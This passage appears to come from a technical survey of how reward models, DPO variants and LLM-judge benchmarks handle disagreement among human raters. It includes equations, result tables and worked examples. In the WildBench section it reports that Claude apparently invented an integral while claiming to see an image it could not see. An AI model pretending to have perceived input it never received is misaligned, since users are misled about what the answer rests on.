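| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

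The new model detected contested pairs better than the standard one and was just as accurate. The earlier model, trained with a loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, did not account for ties or the strength of preferences.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If 15% of pairs are strongly contested and the detector's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about a quarter of the top 15% it flags would be strongly contested. That's better than the 15% random selection would find, but a developer who dropped the flagged pairs would mostly be dropping pairs that aren't strongly contested. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a language model on any of these rewards, so their results don't directly measure the effect on instruction-following.

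### What votes reveal about the spread

The earlier model also had a mathematical problem, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes. If the data record only which response won, a model with normally distributed rewards predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ leaves this probability unchanged, so votes alone can't determine how large the spread is. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt, and a large $\sigma$ on one prompt would then mean the same as a small one on another. The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues used avoid this, because doubling everything would push more of the curve past 1.5 and predict too many significant preferences.

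The anchor method instead adds two labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low bar and above a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its mean must be 0 and its $\sigma$ 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but $\sigma$ is 2. The paper proves that two bars are always enough to determine the mean and $\sigma$.

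The paper reports consistent improvements on four datasets of contested preferences, both in reward modelling and in the language models' results after reinforcement learning. But the anchor labels came from other reward models and LLM judges. Each response got a single score, which the researchers compared with the two bars. These labels fix the scale but don't measure how much people's opinions vary. They also give the reward model extra information about quality, so the improvement may not come from handling disagreement better.

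A normal distribution is also limited by having only one peak. If half the raters give a response a 1 and half give it a 5, the curve will be highest at 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposing camps. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often where human disagreement was stronger.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also allows several peaks. Its model gives each possible rating $s$ of a response a probability, and the predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that A gets the higher rating:

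$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t)$$

The paper argues that the flexible output lets the model capture disagreement between raters, but that output isn't enough by itself. With a majority label, the loss is lowest when the model always gives the winner the top rating and the loser the bottom one, so the predicted ratings for each response have a single peak. A 60–40 vote for A doesn't show which response divided the raters. The model could fit that vote by predicting that everyone rates B a 5 while 60% rate A a 9 and 40% rate it a 1, or equally well by predicting that everyone rates A a 5 while 40% rate B a 9 and 60% rate it a 1.

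According to the paper, the model improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. These models started from different language models. Accuracy measures whether a model picks the labelled winner, and a model can do that without representing disagreement.

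### Soft labels in DPO

DPO can use the share of votes directly. A variant called conservative DPO (cDPO) trains on the soft-label loss, so it stops widening the gap once the model's predicted share matches the label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another loss, GDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of votes for the more popular response and $\Delta$ is the reward gap in its favour. The factor $2p-1$ is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 60–40 vote and 0 for an even split, so evenly split pairs have no effect on training.

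The two losses treat a 60–40 pair very differently as training goes on. The table shows how strongly each one widens the gap. A negative number means that the loss narrows it.

| Current gap | DPO on the majority label | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

Both soft-label losses start with a gradient one-fifth the size of ordinary DPO's. cDPO's gradient reaches zero at a gap of 0.405, where the model predicts a 60% share. GDPO's never reaches zero, and at a gap of 3 it is larger than ordinary DPO's. GDPO therefore uses the vote to slow down learning from contested pairs, but doesn't teach the model how large the majority was. Afzali and colleagues slowed learning in a similar way by multiplying the whole loss by the same factor.

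The GDPO paper tested these losses on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. The data covered summaries, helpful and harmless conversations, and plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a movie. One version of the planning data left out all pairs with labels of 0.8 or higher. The figures show how often the trained model's answers beat those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L.

| Training data | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
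|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversations | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversations | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, no labels of 0.8 or higher | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO beat ordinary DPO by 2 to 3 points on all five datasets. But cDPO, the loss whose target is the correct share, did worse than ordinary DPO on four of them. The gap was largest, at 16 points, when all the remaining labels were moderate.

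The paper's explanation is a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. On the planning data, cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which response would win, averaged over three kinds of test pair. But when a chatbot writes its most likely response, that response has to be the best one, and accurately predicting how often each response would win doesn't help.

The choice of $\beta$ may matter too. cDPO fixes the target gap, and the gap scales with $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ would let the model move further from its starting point. Soft labels also helped in some combinations with IPO, another variant of DPO. On harmless conversations, IPO's win rate rose from 80.4% to 81.9% with ordinary soft labels and to 87.2% with geometric averaging.

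Each soft label $p$ was PaLM 2-L's probability of naming the first of two responses as better, not a share of human votes. A label of 0.6 therefore reflects one model's uncertainty. The researchers made new pairs because most labels in the usual datasets were between 0.95 and 1. PaLM 2-L also judged the final comparisons, which favors any method that learned that model's preferences well.

### A separate training strength for each pair

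In ordinary DPO, $\beta$ is the same for every pair. Since the reward gap includes $\beta$, GDPO amounts to giving each pair its own value, $\beta(2p-1)$. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, set this value with language models instead of votes. Three models, each with three versions of the instructions, estimated how large the difference between two responses was and how confident they were that the dataset had labelled the right winner. Both estimates ran from 0 to 1, and the value for each pair was

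$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

averaged over the three models. A serious factual error with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 would get a $\beta$ of 0.22. A difference in tone with values of 0.3 and 0.4 would get 0.06.

At the first step, the pair with the factual error has 3.6 times as much influence as the pair that differs in tone. But a larger $\beta$ also makes the loss level off sooner. Once the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by about 10, both pairs have equal influence, and after that the pair that differs in tone has more. He and colleagues prove that a separate $\beta$ isn't equivalent to a fixed weight on the loss. They say a small $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, but in the objective DPO is derived from, a small $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away.

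They trained four models on 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, with these length-corrected win rates:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8% | 39.0% | 13.7% | 30.7% |
| Random $\beta$ for each pair | 6.0% | 39.4% | – | 32.0% |
| DPO, best of three $\beta$ values | 7.5% | 41.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Average of all three annotating models | 6.8% | 41.0% | – | 34.2% |
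| Best version of the method | 7.6% | 42.2% | 31.2% | 34.2% |

The best version beat tuned DPO on two models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. He and colleagues picked that version separately for each model, using the same benchmark scores they reported, so gains this small could easily be luck. The version that averages all the annotating models, which they recommend as a default, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models with results. It did beat random values, so the annotations contain some useful information. With this method, a developer may not need to test several values of $\beta$ for each new model.

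### Predicting each rater's answer

Soft labels pool raters' judgments, which can make the data inconsistent. Suppose different groups of people label two social media posts that contain the same insult. If most of the first group find it offensive and most of the second don't, the posts get opposite majority labels, even though every rater was consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) makes this argument for modelling each rater separately.

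One method uses a shared network that reads the text and a small output layer for each rater. Each post updates only the output layers of the raters who labelled it, along with the shared network. When the model needs a single answer, it takes a majority vote across the output layers. On seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, this worked as well as or better than training on majority labels. Disagreement among the output layers also tracked disagreement among raters better than standard measures of uncertainty did, so it could be used to decide when to refer a case to a person.

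This approach needs many labels from each rater. The 18 people in the hate speech dataset averaged about 4,800 posts each. MultiPref's raters averaged fewer than 180 judgments each, and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to agree, which is one way to share data between similar raters.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tested 14 training methods on six datasets, including hate speech, moral judgments and legal problems. Two of the simplest methods, training on every label separately and training on soft labels, did best. Each clearly beat majority voting in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Training a separate model for each rater and using a loss based on the distance between distributions took fourth and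 fifth place overall.

This advantage was much more reliable for predicting disagreement than for predicting the majority's answer. Four of the six measures score how closely a model matches the spread of human labels, which majority voting discards. On those measures, soft labels beat majority voting in 50 of 52 cases. On the two standard measures, which use only the most popular label, soft labels did better in 18 of 26 cases, but in only 6 of 12 for the largest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

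Kurniawan and colleagues found that training Llama on every label beat training it on soft labels on some datasets, although the average loss is mathematically the same. Training the soft-label models for the same number of steps didn't improve them, so longer training wasn't the reason. This slightly strengthens the case for keeping every rating, which also gave Ali and colleagues their largest reduction in toxicity. But Kurniawan and colleagues' tasks were all classification with a fixed set of labels, so the result may not apply to a chatbot, which has to write its answer.

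### Acting on detected disagreement

Even if a reward model can detect disagreement, the variance has no effect on the language model's behavior when reinforcement learning uses only the mean reward. Chua and colleagues make the related point that training methods designed for diverse preferences can still end up selecting one acceptable response and discarding the others.

A developer could subtract a penalty for disagreement from each response's mean rating. If five raters all give one response a 4 and give another 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, both have a mean of 4. Subtracting half the standard deviation leaves the first at 4 and lowers the second to 3.2. A model trained on these scores would favour answers that nobody dislikes over answers that most people love but a few dislike.

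Zhang and colleagues discuss other ways a model can respond to prompts that raters disagree about. If a prompt is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user meant or answer several interpretations at once. If people disagree about whether a request is safe, the developer can set a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever any users would want a refusal.

These options don't suit every kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues traced more disagreements to length and detail than to ambiguous prompts. Users would soon tire of being asked how long an answer they want, and covering several interpretations makes the answer longer, which not everyone wants. A saved preference for short or detailed answers would probably work better.

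Many users also want a direct answer. The choice between a gold and a silver necklace may depend on the person, but saying so may not help much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is critical but dislike one in casual conversation. Weak detectors would make this problem worse, because a model would often hedge or ask questions when nearly everyone wanted the same thing.

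Whether a model should ask the user to clarify a prompt depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose 60% of users mean one thing by a prompt and 40% mean another. If the model always asks, every user has to send an extra message, whereas if it answers the more common interpretation, only 40% have to correct it. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad for the user as a question. That's unlikely when someone asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, but quite possible when they ask it to delete records from a real one.

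## How instruction-following benchmarks treat contested cases

Most of the evidence that selecting training examples improves instruction-following comes from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. On both, an LLM judge picks the better of two answers. A model that asks a sensible question gets no reply, and it can lose points even if asking would serve the user well. How the judge handles contested cases therefore affects which training methods appear to work.

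### From answers to a win rate

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the baseline scores 50%.

Long answers used to raise this score a great deal. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own normal answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction $x$:

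$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\Big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $\phi$ is the effect of length, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability with the length difference set to zero. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ were 0, $\phi$ were 1 and every answer were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the uncorrected win rate would be 68% and the corrected one 50%.

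The length correction narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers, but win rates still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 8B model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. Many of the gains in the training experiments are smaller than this 6-point difference.

AlpacaEval's length control estimates which answer the judge would choose if both were equally long. It doesn't account for some people wanting long answers and others short ones, the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy. A model that learned which length each user likes would get no credit for it.

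Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of anonymous models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) chose them from 200,000 candidates. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and the researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six. A judge model writes its own answer first, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model on a five-point scale, so a large loss counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. An optional correction adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists.

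Arena-Hard filters prompts by seven qualities, one of which is that the prompt asks for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". A prompt can lack this quality and still pass, but the filter probably removes many underspecified prompts. Arena-Hard is therefore a weak test of how a model handles ambiguity, although people can still disagree about the style of an answer to a clear prompt.

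### Naming a winner when people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge the Arena-Hard instructions and had it compare pairs of responses that people had already rated. The table shows how often the judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human judgments | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
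| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. The judge named a winner 7 percentage points less often on contested pairs overall, but just as often as on agreed pairs when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. That second figure has a margin of error of about 11 points because the test set had fewer than 100 such pairs. Like the reward models, the judge detected near-ties better than divided opinion.

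Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. If the aim is to estimate how many people prefer a model, a judge that outputs probabilities would be more accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer a model's answer on every prompt. A judge that outputs a probability of 0.6 each time would give the model a win rate of 60%, which is correct. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite would give it 100%, and a judge that calls every pair a tie would give it 50%.

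These errors do more damage when one model consistently takes an approach that the judge marks down, such as refusing or asking questions, than when the errors favour each model about equally often.

### Refusals and requests for clarification

To look for such patterns, Zhang and colleagues examined the contested MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In some pairs, one response complied and the other refused. In others, both refused, but only one refusal had a particular feature.

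| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, against a refusal | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refusal that criticises the user or the request | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refusal that encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refusal that suggests another solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Refusal that clearly states it can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge usually favoured compliance, and it favoured refusals with advice or criticism over plain ones. Length may explain part of this, since refusals with advice are usually longer. The results also don't include how the human votes divided. If two-thirds of the raters also preferred the complying responses, the judge would be following the majority rather than adding its own bias.

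To study ambiguity, the researchers used underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written. GPT-4o sorted three models' responses into those that covered several interpretations and those that asked for clarification. A judge then scored each response separately out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification.

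This doesn't show which approach users prefer, because no people rated the responses. The judge also scored the question without seeing the answer that would have followed it, so the score could reflect the drawbacks of asking but not the benefits.

### The WildBench check

Zhang and colleagues then looked for contested cases in WildBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They ran their reward model, which predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 5, on the answers of five leading models. For each answer, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, then averaged the products for each prompt. They read the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

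Of these contested cases, 21 compared a complying answer with a refusal, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another 8 had underspecified prompts. In 6 of those 8, one of the models asked for clarification instead of answering, and its response lost in 5 of the 6.

Only some of the individual cases are open to reasonable disagreement. One user wanted a mature story with a detailed fight between two video game characters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and scored 8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and scored 4. People could reasonably prefer either response. Another user linked to an image of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't see the image, asked for the expression and scored 3. Claude thanked the user for the image, solved an integral and scored 8. If Claude had received only the link, it must have invented the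 integral, and most people who checked would prefer GPT-4 Turbo's honest answer. The judge's preference there looks more like a mistake than a legitimate difference of opinion.

Nobody collected human votes on these prompts, so the check doesn't establish that people would disagree about them. The reward model that selected them was only moderately good at finding contested pairs. The check also had no random set of 50 prompts for comparison. The unanimous preference for compliance in 21 cases is still striking, especially since 18% of refusals had won in the MultiPref comparison.

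Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a judge from penalising a developer's refusal policy, but the benchmark would no longer measure how a model handles such requests. Benchmark designers could instead score these prompts separately against a stated policy, for example by checking whether a model refuses the requests its developer wants it to refuse.

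### Effects on comparisons of training methods

A model that learned from disagreement to ask or hedge could score lower even if it follows instructions just as well. Suppose it asks for clarification on 5% of prompts and matches the competing model on the rest. If it loses five-sixths of the comparisons on that 5% instead of half, as the WildBench cases very roughly suggest, its overall win rate falls from 50% to 48.3%. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which estimates each rater's reliability, usually improved on ordinary DPO by only one to three points, so an effect of this size could hide a real improvement or reverse the ranking of two methods.

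It isn't known whether this happened in any of the training experiments. Most of them changed which pairs the model learned from and didn't directly train it to ask questions or hedge. Researchers could find out by counting how often each trained model refuses, asks a question or covers several interpretations, and calculating the win rate with and without those responses. They could also have a simulated user answer the model's questions and let the judge compare the final responses.

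A bigger problem may be that the labels and the judge reflect the same preferences. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, and AlpacaEval's usual judge is also a GPT-4 model. When a developer drops the UltraFeedback pairs that don't fit the general pattern, the trained model may get better at writing what GPT-4 prefers, whether or not people agree with GPT-4 on those pairs.

### Agreement with human rankings

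The main defence of judge-based win rates is that they rank models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 before controlling for response length and 0.98 after.

Li, Chiang and colleagues later tested 20 leading models and got lower figures for AlpacaEval. They also compared the benchmarks with a Chatbot Arena ranking that used harder English prompts and corrected for style. In the table, separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench is an older, smaller benchmark.

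| Benchmark | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Correlation with style-corrected ranking | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.949 | 87.4% |
| Arena-Hard with style correction | – | 0.986 | 86.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control | 0.919 | 0.881 | 83.2% |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.907 | 22.6% |

These correlations are high, but they date from 2024 and describe models that developers have since replaced. They also cover models of very different quality, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, while a training study often compares two versions of one model that differ by a point or two. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can detect such small differences. MT-Bench's ranking was close to the human one, but the benchmark could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs.

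Correlations with Chatbot Arena can't show that the judges handle disagreement well, because Chatbot Arena also pools votes into one score per model. If 60% of voters like a model's style and 40% dislike it, the ranking reflects only the overall advantage.

There is some evidence that judges can predict the majority's choice on individual pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports a test that leaves out one rater at a time, then compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. 84.1% of the time, the judge matched the remaining raters at least as well as the excluded rater did, and it agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs. The test covered persuasive arguments on one topic. A judge can do well on it without showing that a minority exists, because the single vote it is compared with doesn't show that either.

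### Scoring judges against the spread of opinion

A benchmark could instead compare a judge's predicted share of votes with the actual share. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. One judge gives A a probability of 1.0, and another gives it 0.45. Only the first agrees with the majority label, but the second is much closer to the human split, with a squared error of 0.02 compared with 0.16.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how much this choice of measure matters. They point out that a rater who finds two labels reasonable usually has to pick one. If people tend to pick one label and the judge the other, they will seem to disagree even when they see the example the same way.

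Researchers tested five language models as judges of toxic comments. For each measure of agreement, they took the top-ranked judge and checked how often it would make the same decision as human raters about which comments to block. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer and didn't record how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions about that number.

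If 30% would have accepted it, the standard measure, agreement with the majority label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched 55% of the human decisions, although Mistral Small matched 84%. If none would have accepted it, the standard measure again selected Claude, which now matched 61% of decisions, while a measure based on the full set of acceptable labels selected Mistral Small, which matched only 6%. A measure that accounts for disagreement can therefore lead to a worse choice if it relies on a wrong guess about what raters would accept. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters directly, by letting them mark every reasonable answer or by adding an option such as "maybe".

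In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected far more human judgments per example than most preference datasets have. They had 25 people rate each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They also collected 25 judgments on each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt. Scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges all correlated clearly less with the average human rating on examples where people disagreed.

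Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Contested pairs tend to have similar average ratings, and small differences are harder to predict, particularly when the 25 raters are so divided that their average is uncertain. Testing how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 24 would show how much of the drop is specific to models. Jiang and colleagues compared the models only with average ratings, but their data would also allow a comparison with the full spread of opinion.

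Replacing the 25 people with several LLM judges would be cheaper, but the judges may not be independent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, combined the votes of eight recent models. The majority vote matched the human label of A, B or tie only about half the time. Five of the models agreed more with one another than with the other three, so the eight votes carried less information than eight independent votes would have. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the panel.

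Consistent verdicts aren't enough to validate a judge either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests judges without human labels, by checking whether their verdicts are stable and whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge that always sides with people who like long answers could pass both tests.

Testing a new chatbot is harder than testing a judge, because the chatbot writes answers that nobody has voted on. The benchmark needs either new votes or a judge that accurately predicts how people's votes would split. AlpacaEval already averages probabilities, so it could use such predictions without changing how it calculates a win rate.
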